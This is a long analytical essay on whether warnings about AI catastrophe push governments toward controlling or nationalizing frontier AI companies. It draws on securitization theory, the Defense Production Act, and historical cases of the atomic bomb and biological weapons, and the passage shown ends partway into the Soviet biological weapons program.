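# Whether warnings about AI danger lead governments to take control of AI

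## What securitization is and how the argument runs

Many researchers and company heads warn that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them) could cause a catastrophe. Most want restraint, such as slower development or limits on what companies may release. Their critics reply that a government that believes the warnings will treat AI as a national security asset and bring it under state control.

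*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, makes the critics' case that the more the heads of American AI companies describe their technology as close to a weapon, or as decisive for civilization, the stronger the grounds they give for state authority over it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects comparisons between his chips and atomic bombs, and the essay interprets his objection as a warning that the comparison could become self-fulfilling.

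The claim that warnings about AI danger cause governments to take control of AI needs an explanation of how a warning turns into government action. Political scientists have one, called securitization theory. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

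Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it took shape. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked how people come to treat something as a security matter, whereas security scholars had traditionally asked how well a state could defend itself against attack from outside. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short introduction to the theory, illustrates this by comparing road deaths with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Most societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, but since September 2001 governments have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance, suspended rights and wars.

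The process starts when a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger. It is often a state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or an animal species. The speaker then calls for extraordinary measures, such as emergency powers or the use of force, that the ordinary rules of politics would not permit.

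This alone is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization when its audience accepts it, meaning the people whose acceptance makes the extraordinary measures possible, such as the public, legislators and other officials. Buzan and his co-authors treat the declaration as a speech act, a term they took from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances do things rather than describe them. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married.

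In this theory, a politician securitizes a threat through the same steps whether the threat is real, exaggerated or imaginary. A critic can therefore think that warnings about AI lead to state control without denying that AI is dangerous.

*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) summarizes the book's three conditions that make acceptance more likely. The speaker has to follow what Buzan and his co-authors call the grammar of security, which means talking about survival and urgency. The speaker also needs authority with the audience. It helps if the alleged threat has features that people already find threatening.

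François Hollande, then president of France, met all three in November 2015. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, goes through his speech after the attacks in Paris on November 13. Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists, said the Islamic State group had to be destroyed, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The move succeeded, and in the following months he stepped up French air strikes in Syria and the security forces used domestic powers they would not have had in ordinary times.

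Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq in 2003 never won the British public's moral support, but Parliament gave its formal agreement and Britain went to war. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of securitization research, recounts the episode from a study by Paul Roe. George W. Bush, by contrast, persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use.

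### Whether words are enough

Blair's case exposes a weakness in the condition that an issue counts as securitized only when "the audience" accepts it, because someone has to say which audience. Stritzel complains that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters most, what follows when there are several, or when any of them has been persuaded. He also asks what persuasion could mean when the speaker is a dictator.

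Balzacq and his co-authors agree that the original theory treats the audience only minimally. They report that researchers can partly fix this by looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers someone to act. In Blair's case that was Parliament. For frontier AI in the United States it may be a very small group, because a president and a handful of senior officials can do a good deal under existing law. A warning that has little effect on most voters may still matter if those few people believe it. Conversely, a letter with thousands of signatures shows that people made a securitizing move, but it is little evidence of whether the enabling audience accepted it.

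One suggestion in the literature is to treat a change in policy as evidence that officials accepted a warning. Balzacq and his co-authors see a difficulty in this, since policy can change a little or a lot. A worse problem for the argument about AI is that it can become circular. A critic might infer that officials accepted a warning because they took control of something, and then use that acceptance to explain why they took control. Evidence of acceptance has to come from something other than the measure itself, such as the reasons officials gave each other before they acted.

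Stritzel's larger complaint is that the Copenhagen School puts too much weight on words. He proposes to study three things together: the text of the warning, the context of existing beliefs, and the positional power of the people involved, meaning their ability to shape what others believe. His example, organized crime in the United States, shows how much a researcher would miss by reading only the speeches. Officials built it up into a national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, drawing on stories from Prohibition and on Hollywood's image of the gangster with his suit and Thompson gun. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, worked for a long time in the background, using its control of information that others depended on.

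Balzacq's own definition likewise replaces the single decisive utterance with a collection of practices, including metaphors, policy tools and images, which the actor uses in a particular context. Not everyone has followed him. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a field still divided between a "philosophical" and a "sociological" reading of the theory. The disagreement is over how far a speech act can change its context and how far its force depends on that context.

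The choice between the two readings matters for anyone who says that a warning "provoked" a government. If a speech act can create a new situation by its own force, a sufficiently alarming statement about AI might do so, and whoever made it would bear much of the responsibility. If Stritzel is right, the statement is one cause among several. A defense ministry that already fears a rival, and already has the money and legal power to act, needs little persuading and might have acted a month later in response to something else. But some speakers still bear responsibility under the sociological reading. The head of an AI company has positional power that an outside academic lacks, because officials depend on the company for information about its own models, and this makes the company head's warning harder to dismiss.

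Speakers also have limited control over how their audience understands them. Stritzel describes how people translate a new threat into existing discourse. An official who works mainly on rival states will probably understand a warning about AI in terms of that rivalry, whatever the speaker meant.

### Nation or humanity, threat or risk

The theory calls the two frames national securitization and macrosecuritization. In national securitization, the referent object is the nation, and the danger usually comes from a rival state. In macrosecuritization, the referent object is something larger than a state; for AI, it is humanity. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced macrosecuritization in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* to fill a gap in their earlier work, which had concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups can easily present each other as threats, while a speaker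 who wants to protect the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Because humanity has no parliament or army, a warning on its behalf has to go to national governments, whose officials answer to their own nations. The political scientist Sears studied earlier attempts at macrosecuritization and found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason they failed.

Protecting a state and protecting everyone can require the same measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the example of a state that fears biological weapons made with AI's help. It requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which makes everyone else safer too. Similarly, when a government makes companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against a foreign rival, this also keeps the weights from terrorists.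 When the two aims conflict, it is usually because the state wants the technology for itself. It militarizes AI and speeds up its own development, which makes agreement with other states harder. So a warning can still serve its original purpose after officials recast it as a matter of national security.

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), a study of climate politics, distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible. Framing a danger as a threat justifies exceptional measures to fend it off, including secrecy and action without the usual constraints. Framing it as a risk justifies precautions such as safety margins, monitoring and long-term planning to manage those conditions. In normal politics, which involves neither framing, people weigh a measure against other goods and settle on a compromise.

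In the biological case, "A hostile state is using AI to build a pathogen" describes a threat, and a listener who believes it will think of intelligence agencies and perhaps of military force. "Models with this knowledge make it easier for anyone to build a pathogen" describes a risk, and it suggests testing models and screening orders of synthetic DNA. Either sentence could come from someone worried about one country or about everybody, so whether a warning describes a threat or a risk doesn't settle whom it is meant to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI and found a mixture of these framings.

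Scholars disagree about whether risk-based framing is securitization. Corry treats it as a distinct kind of politics with its own advantages and dangers, whereas Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it risk-based securitization. Under either label, a government can take a warning about AI entirely seriously and respond with precautions that leave the normal political process in place. People who warn about AI mostly hope for that outcome, but their critics doubt that governments will stop at precautions.

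### Degrees of state control

"State control" can mean many things, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the term differently. The Cairo Review divides state control into stages and predicts that the United States will move through them gradually, if at all, rather than seize a company overnight.

| Stage | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what companies are building, through reporting and testing | President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters |
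| Conditional permission | A say over whether, when and to whom a company releases a model | The temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026, at the government's direction |
| Operational integration | Classified or directed work inside or alongside the company | Anthropic's engineers working within the National Security Agency on cyber operations |
| Ownership | The company itself, or a share of it | No takeover of a frontier AI company; the nearest American precedent is the government's stake in the chip maker Intel |

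The Defense Production Act is the law that comes up most often in this connection. Congress passed it in 1950, and it lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The original act had seven parts, called titles, one of which covered the power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with those over wages and prices, labor disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three titles remain in use. Title I lets the president require a business to accept federal contracts and give them priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III covers the expansion of productive capacity, and Title VII contains general provisions.

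A president who wanted to seize an AI company outright would therefore need some other authority, but the Defense Production Act still gives the government powers short of that. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that these powers go beyond military equipment and commandeering, and that they could apply substantially to AI. Biden's reporting rule was based on the Act.

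It is less certain how much the Defense Production Act lets the government demand from an unwilling AI company. The defense secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Lawfare), then concluded that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. If it wants a model without the company's contractual limits on use, he wrote, it could argue that this is the same product on different terms. If the model is instead considered a new product, the statute is ambiguous about whether the government can compel a company to supply it.

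Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and that December Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill proposed extending them for another five years. In October 2026 the Trump administration was still turning to the Act, this time to raise gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News's *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

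The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, but its use for fuel prices is not exceptional. The Congressional Research Service lists other uses, for the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and mineral production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the Act has become a general tool of presidential economic policy under an ever wider definition of national defense. Whether or not one shares his politics, presidents use the Act because it is available, so invoking it for AI does not by itself show that anyone in government has come to see AI as a threat to survival.

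The lower end of the table has a similar problem, because ordinary regulation also involves visibility and permission. A drug company reports its trial results to a regulator and waits for approval before it sells anything, and nobody describes the pharmaceutical industry as nationalized. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say Biden's reporting rule fits comfortably within normal politics, as similar requirements do in medicine and aviation. They think a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability would be different, and would probably require securitization first. The Cairo Review treats the same reporting rule as an early step of soft nationalization, because it established the principle that the state may look inside frontier AI companies in exceptional ways.

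Under soft nationalization, the state controls AI companies that remain privately owned. It gains visibility into their work, makes permission conditional, and integrates their operations with its own. The line between this and regulation is blurry, but the two can be distinguished in practice. A regulator applies published rules to every company in an industry, chiefly to prevent harm to others, and a company that follows the rules decides for itself what to build and whom to serve. Under soft nationalization, officials steer particular companies toward the state's own purposes or decide case by case who may use a particular model. Ownership goes further by changing who has the legal right to run the company or profit from it. A small stake, such as the one in Intel, counts as partial ownership, though it may give the government less practical influence than a large classified contract would.

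### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the critics' argument comes to four premises.

1. The state accepts the warning. Officials with the power to act come to believe that frontier AI is a danger on the scale its critics describe.
2. The state hears "strategic asset" rather than "shared hazard".
3. The state takes control of the technology, rather than regulating it or stopping it.
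4. The state would not have done so without the warning.

All four have to hold. Officials who dismiss a warning won't act on it. If they accept the warning but see the danger as one that all countries share, they have reason to negotiate, or to halt their own companies. If they respond with ordinary regulation, the people who gave the warning have roughly what they asked for. And if the state would have taken control anyway, the warning came first but wasn't the cause.

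A government can come to see an AI hazard as an asset because the same capability can be both. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is a danger to whoever runs the software and useful to an intelligence agency. Anyone who warns that AI could be catastrophic is also saying that it is powerful. The Cairo Review criticizes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for conflating the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. An official who hears both claims from the same person needs little further reasoning to support a national program. An official who hears only that AI endangers everyone, and that no country can safely build it, would have to ignore part of the message to reach that conclusion. The content of a warning should therefore make a difference, and a critic who treats all warnings as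 alike is probably claiming too much.

Control is not the obvious response to a hazard, so the argument has to explain why a state would prefer it to a ban. The usual explanation is that a government fears that if it stops its own companies, a rival government will not do the same. That is plausible, but it requires a capable rival, and whether one exists does not depend on anyone's warnings.

The fourth premise is hard to establish because pressures other than warnings could also lead to state control. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward directed work or outright ownership: a model crossing a recognized threshold of dangerous capability, the government losing track of what companies are doing, the armed forces coming to depend on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence or a Chinese breakthrough would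 move officials even if nobody had ever spoken of catastrophe. Warnings play their clearest role when a model crosses a capability threshold, which the Cairo Review considers a stronger trigger if the company itself admits that general release is unsafe. Critics who blame warnings for state control have to show that the warnings added to these other pressures, or at least brought the result forward.

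Limits on companies are a second route to government control, and they can lead there even if officials never fully accept the warning. Suppose a legislature forbids companies to train or release models above some level of capability without permission. A government agency then has to measure capability, inspect the computing clusters and decide on exceptions. This lets the government see what companies are building and decide what they may do, whether or not legislators intended that. If the law exempts work for the armed forces, the state also becomes the only customer for the most capable models, and companies that want to build them have to do so on the state's terms.

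A company can start this process without any law by restricting its own product. In 2026, Anthropic released its model Mythos only to selected organizations. The Cairo Review argues that a company that does this has already accepted the central premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. This is partly right. The company has accepted that someone should decide who gets the model, but not that the Department of War should. But once the company has raised the question of who should decide, officials are free to answer it differently.

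The argument that limits on AI lead to government control also has a weakness, because it depends on whether the limits bind the state too. If a ban covers government laboratories and inspectors enforce it, officials gain a policing power but no model to use. A licensing agency doesn't have to end up directing research either. Drug regulators have licensed their industry for decades without taking it over. Anyone who argues that limits lead to control therefore needs to identify the specific exemption or discretionary power that would give the government control.

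### Four questions for each case

The premises turn into questions that a historical or recent case can answer.

An account of the warnings should say who gave them, what the speakers said was in danger (the "referent object"), and whether they described a threat or a risk. It should also record what they asked for, because a government program would not be an unintended result if they had asked for one.

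Whether the state accepted the warning depends more on the enabling audience than on the public. The best evidence is what officials wrote or said before they acted. What they said afterwards is weaker evidence, because officials who have already decided on a measure will use any justification available. If they did accept the warning, it also matters whether they saw AI as a hazard to everyone or as a weapon.

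If warnings are followed by none of the stages of control, by ordinary regulation, or by a halt to the work, that counts against the critics' argument.

The hardest of the four questions is whether the state would have acted anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Dates help answer it. A plan that officials drew up before anyone warned them is evidence against the argument, and so is an independent motive for the measure, such as a war or a contract dispute. If officials were idle or uninterested until the warning arrived and then acted on its terms, that is evidence for the argument. A warning can also speed up a decision that was already coming or determine which agency makes it. In those cases, the answer is a matter of degree.

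## Scientists' warnings and the atomic bomb, 1939–1946

People who argue about AI and the state often cite the atomic bomb. In 2024 some called for a Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and some executives compare their own company's models to nuclear weapons. Scientists gave governments two different warnings about the bomb. From 1939, physicists warned that Nazi Germany might build one. From 1944, when the US government already ran the whole American bomb project, scientists who had worked on it warned that such weapons endangered everybody and asked for international control.

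### The letter to Roosevelt

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. Other physicists soon saw that each split released neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. A slow reaction could generate power and a fast one could make a bomb. Scientists asked the US Army and Navy for research money, but the military showed little enthusiasm and gave them none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

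Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, then enlisted Albert Einstein, who sent President Roosevelt a letter dated August 2, 1939. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces the letter, which is milder than its reputation. Einstein called a uranium bomb conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction. He thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft but could destroy a port if carried there by boat. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He asked for a trusted person to keep officials informed, help secure uranium ore and seek research money, partly from private donors.

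The letter reached Roosevelt only on October 11, after Germany had invaded Poland. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented it. Gosling (2010) reports in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about the cost, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have atomic bombs. Roosevelt's agreement alone was enough for the government to act.

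The government did little in response. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On November 1 it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments by Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. The Army and Navy provided the first $6,000 in February 1940, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the account the government published after Hiroshima. University laboratories did most of the work in 1939 and 1940, and private foundations paid for most of it. Fermi saw little likelihood of a bomb.

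The government tightened its control of uranium research in June 1940, as France was falling and before anyone in Washington had decided to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee to organize science for war. Bush took over the Uranium Committee and removed its military members. For security, he also blocked further publication of uranium research and kept foreign-born scientists off the committee, including Szilard and the other refugees who had raised the alarm.

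Bush heard the warning about Germany again in early 1941, when the physicist Karl Compton told him that the Germans were undoubtedly making progress and that Briggs was moving too slowly. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, but its committee reported in May that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. In July a second committee could not promise any immediate applications.

### The British finding and the American decision

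In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Their figure was too low, but it implied that a wartime industry could build a bomb. In the memorandum explaining their estimate, they also warned that Germany might already be developing the weapon and that no shelter would protect people from it. They argued that the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb, and urged Britain to start work at once.

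The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to look into whether an atomic bomb was possible. In July 1941 the committee concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in roughly two years.

Briggs locked the British papers in a safe, according to the encyclopedia entry *S 1 Executive Committee*. The physicist Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD committee, had to make the case to American scientists in person, and told them Britain could not afford the project alone. Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had meanwhile received a draft through their own London office.

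Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without further permission. An American committee confirmed the main British conclusions in November and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt returned its report with a handwritten "OK" on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

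The Army took over construction that summer and put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Spending grew, according to Gosling's figures.

| Date | Government money | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000, the first outlay | Roosevelt had accepted Einstein's warning four months earlier |
| December 1941 | $400,000 for one method of separating uranium | The MAUD report, its American confirmation and Pearl Harbor |
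| Mid-1942 | $54 million for the Army's share of the proposed 1943 budget | Scientists had recommended pursuing four methods at once |
| December 1942 | $500 million, approved by Roosevelt | Fermi's team had achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| End of the war | About $2.2 billion in total | The project had employed some 130,000 people at its peak |

### How much the warning caused

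Roosevelt believed the warning about Germany in October 1939 but did little about it for almost two years. Officials evidently also needed reason to think a bomb could be built in time to affect the war, and the MAUD committee gave them one. Gosling credits its report with helping the American effort "turn the corner".

Warnings still played a part, because Frisch and Peierls had put their calculation and their warning in the same document. Fear of Germany also made the British finding more urgent in Washington. If Britain was two years away from a bomb, Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, might be closer.

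The effect of the war is harder to isolate. Two months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt told Bush to hurry, so America's entry into the war did not start the project. But he withheld approval for production until the country was at war. The war in Europe had also led to the creation of Bush's organization, without which the British findings might have stayed in Briggs's safe for longer.

The United States would probably have built the bomb even if Einstein had never written to Roosevelt, though perhaps later. The discovery of fission was public knowledge, Britain had a promising design that it could not afford to develop, and Bush had created his committee to mobilize science in general, including work on radar and anti-submarine warfare. Gosling gives the letter more credit, seeing Roosevelt's approvals in 1942 as following logically from his first tentative steps in 1939. The early money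 did help Fermi and Szilard with their reactor experiments, which became more valuable in 1941, when chemists found that a reactor could make plutonium, a second bomb material. The letter may have brought the plutonium route forward by some months.

The physicists also wanted a state program. Szilard campaigned for an American one, and Frisch and Peierls asked for a British one. They spoke for nations threatened by a rival, and the US government did what they wanted on a scale few of them had imagined. This is good evidence that a warning can help bring about state control, but poor evidence that people who ask for restraint get state control instead.

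German scientists made little progress toward a weapon during the war, but the Allies learned this only in 1944. The United States continued its own project and dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would "have never lifted a finger".

### Warnings on behalf of humanity

In 1944 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" that called for an international organization to prevent nuclear war. They compared the coming world to two machine gunners in a small room, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), an online course. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted openness about atomic research, but Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected the idea when they met that September. Bush and Conant then told the secretary of war that the American and British lead would last three or four years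 at most, and that only international agreements could prevent an arms race.

After the war, the scientists' view reached heads of government. On November 15, 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no defense against nuclear weapons and that saving civilization required international control. It is hard to think of speakers with more authority to make a securitizing move on humanity's behalf.

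*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) turned the idea into a plan the following March. Its main author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The report proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest.

Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the American version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, 2025). Once the authority was working, countries would stop making bombs and destroy those they had. Baruch added penalties for violators and a rule that no country could use its UN veto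 to escape them. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had deliberately avoided both subjects.

The two powers disagreed about when the United States should give up its bombs. The United States would reduce its arsenal only in stages, as each part of the control system came into force. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted abolition first and refused to give up its veto. Soviet negotiators argued that negotiations could not be fair while only one side could threaten the other with the bomb. American officials feared Soviet troops in eastern Europe while their own army was going home.

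Neither side changed its position. On July 1, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll while foreign observers watched. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31. Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, records that the Soviet Union rejected a further majority report in September 1947, and by 1948 the commission had in effect given up.

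Congress was deciding in the same months who would run the American program. In July 1945, before Hiroshima, an official committee had drafted a bill that would have given a commission with strong military representation much the same powers as the Manhattan Project. Bush, Conant and Groves supported it in Congress that autumn, arguing that only government control could prevent misuse. Many of the project's scientists objected to military control of peacetime research, and to penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches. Their lobbying slowed the bill until Truman abandoned it. On August 1, 1946, he signed a replacement, the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the Army's monopoly on atomic research and development to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians.

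Bush and Conant had warned of an arms race that would endanger everyone, and a year later they testified that the technology's danger was a reason for a national monopoly. A critic of AI warnings could cite this as evidence that such warnings lead to government control, but the monopoly already existed, and officials had drafted a law to continue it before the public knew there was a bomb. The scientists who campaigned against military control changed which part of the state held the technology. Supporters of international control did not want to leave it in private hands either; they wanted a public authority above the nations, and when that failed, the national monopoly remained.

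### Why states did not act for humanity

The attempt at international control was one of three main cases in Nathan Sears's University of Toronto dissertation, defended in October 2022, according to a tribute by Lecavalier (2023). The others were the biological weapons treaty and AI since 2014. Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to make humanity safe. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI, quotes this definition.

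Sears argues that the great powers decide the outcome, and he explains their choices by three variables: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much domestic influence the rival groups presenting the issue as a security threat have, and what political leaders believe about the threat. When these favor treating the danger as a matter of national security ("national securitization"), leaders fear the rival power more than the common danger and put national power first.

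The events of 1946 fit this account well. America's monopoly on the bomb made the balance of power unstable, since American advisers expected to lose it within a few years. At home, Groves opposed the scientists and was intent on protecting the American lead. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Because every variable worked against international control, however, this case cannot show which mattered most.

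Warnings on behalf of humanity do sometimes succeed. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes among the wider set of cases that Sears examined. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that the biological weapons treaty belongs on the list, because the Soviet Union cheated on it. Even so, the list makes it hard to argue that such warnings inevitably end in a national project.

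Sears's theory is also narrower than the critics' argument about AI. He explains why states fail to protect humanity after a warning, which does not show that the warning made them take control of the technology. In the atomic case, the warning cannot have caused the state to take control, because it had done so years earlier.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov put more weight on how people think about time. Their paper, *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argues that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" dangers to the whole world, in effect treating them as permanent. They find this tendency in the atomic debates of the 1940s and in climate talks four decades later.

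*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on Sears to explain why states kept the bomb once they had it. When scientists invented it, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. By the time that danger was widely recognized, armed forces and alliances depended on the weapon, and giving it up had become difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

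The article's other explanation is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, although a war would be far worse if it came. The chance of disaster in any one year may be low, so the people alive now get most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations, who will face the same temptation. Surveys support part of this explanation. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. The article raises the possibility that AI could become locked in similarly. If it does, the timing of a warning would matter a great deal. The Chicago scientists wrote theirs before anyone had tested a bomb, but the government had already been building the factories for over a year.

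### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nobody could sell an atomic bomb to the public, and only a government could pay for one. Private foundations supported the early laboratory work, but producing the material for a bomb was beyond their means. SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* quotes Bohr as saying in 1939 that this could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". When Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant, its managers resisted and told him that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. He had to appeal to the company's patriotism.

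The US government therefore had no private owners to displace, because it created the atomic industry itself, in secret, and hired companies to work in it. Frontier AI was developed by private companies that fund their research with investors' money and sell the results to the public. To gain comparable control, a government would have to buy out those owners, compel them or persuade them to cooperate, all in view of courts and customers. How easily Washington acquired its atomic monopoly is thus a poor guide to how easily it could acquire one in AI. But a government also has less reason to want ownership now, because it can get the technology as a customer.

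Civilian atomic energy was also mostly a hope in 1946. Many proposals for international control, including Baruch's, began with the point that nuclear energy could serve both peaceful and military purposes (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). But no power station ran on it yet, and no company stood to lose a market if an international authority took charge. A similar authority for AI would have to take over or restrict products that people already use every day.

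## Biological weapons and gene splicing, 1969–1976

Scientists also raised alarms about biology, and the US government responded very differently. In 1969 it gave up its biological weapons, and in the mid-1970s it left oversight of the new technique of gene splicing to a health agency. Over the same years, the Soviet Union secretly used gene splicing in a growing weapons program.

### The American renunciation

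By 1969 the United States had spent about 25 years developing biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the program had only just come to fruition when President Nixon ended it. On November 25 he renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate people, and the following February he renounced toxins too. The government destroyed its stocks over the next three years but continued research on defenses. Nixon also ordered the conversion of Fort Detrick, the program's main laboratory, into a cancer research center, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

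Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had warned against the weapons. He was a friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks their friendship played a significant role in the decision. Meselson's warning therefore reached the enabling audience almost directly, and the government responded by giving up the technology.

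The administration also had selfish reasons for renouncing biological weapons. It considered them unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials hoped the renunciation would discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. These cost far less than nuclear weapons, so their spread would mostly have helped countries weaker than the United States.

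A weapon can perform well in trials and still add little to an arsenal of hydrogen bombs, which is why biological weapons could be called useless just as they started to work. Nixon was also under pressure over chemical and biological warfare in general, and giving up biological weapons was an easy concession because it left him free to keep using herbicides in Vietnam.

### The treaty that followed

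Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final wording. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Nixon told the Senate in August 1972 that the convention would make both the United States and the world more secure.

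The order of events supports the claim that national self-interest came first and the treaty second. Nixon acted alone in 1969 and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The treaty he later signed required the United States to give up only what he had already decided to do without, and it bound other countries too. Baruch's plan of 1946 had been much harder to accept because it asked the United States to surrender the weapon it valued most. The convention, one of the cases Sears studied, is weak evidence that a warning on humanity's behalf can overcome national interest, because American officials in 1969 did not have to choose between the two.

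Warnings may still have mattered, because officials have to work out what serves the national interest. If Meselson helped persuade Kissinger that biological weapons were a liability, he changed the policy without asking anyone to put humanity's interests ahead of the country's.

The convention has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programs are hard to identify. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, still call it a remarkable achievement. They count 188 member states and report no documented biological attack by one state on another in the fifty years since the convention took effect in March 1975.

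### The secret Soviet program

Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government decided to do "essentially the opposite" at about the time Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet government set up a large program to exploit the new biotechnology, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and kept expanding the program.

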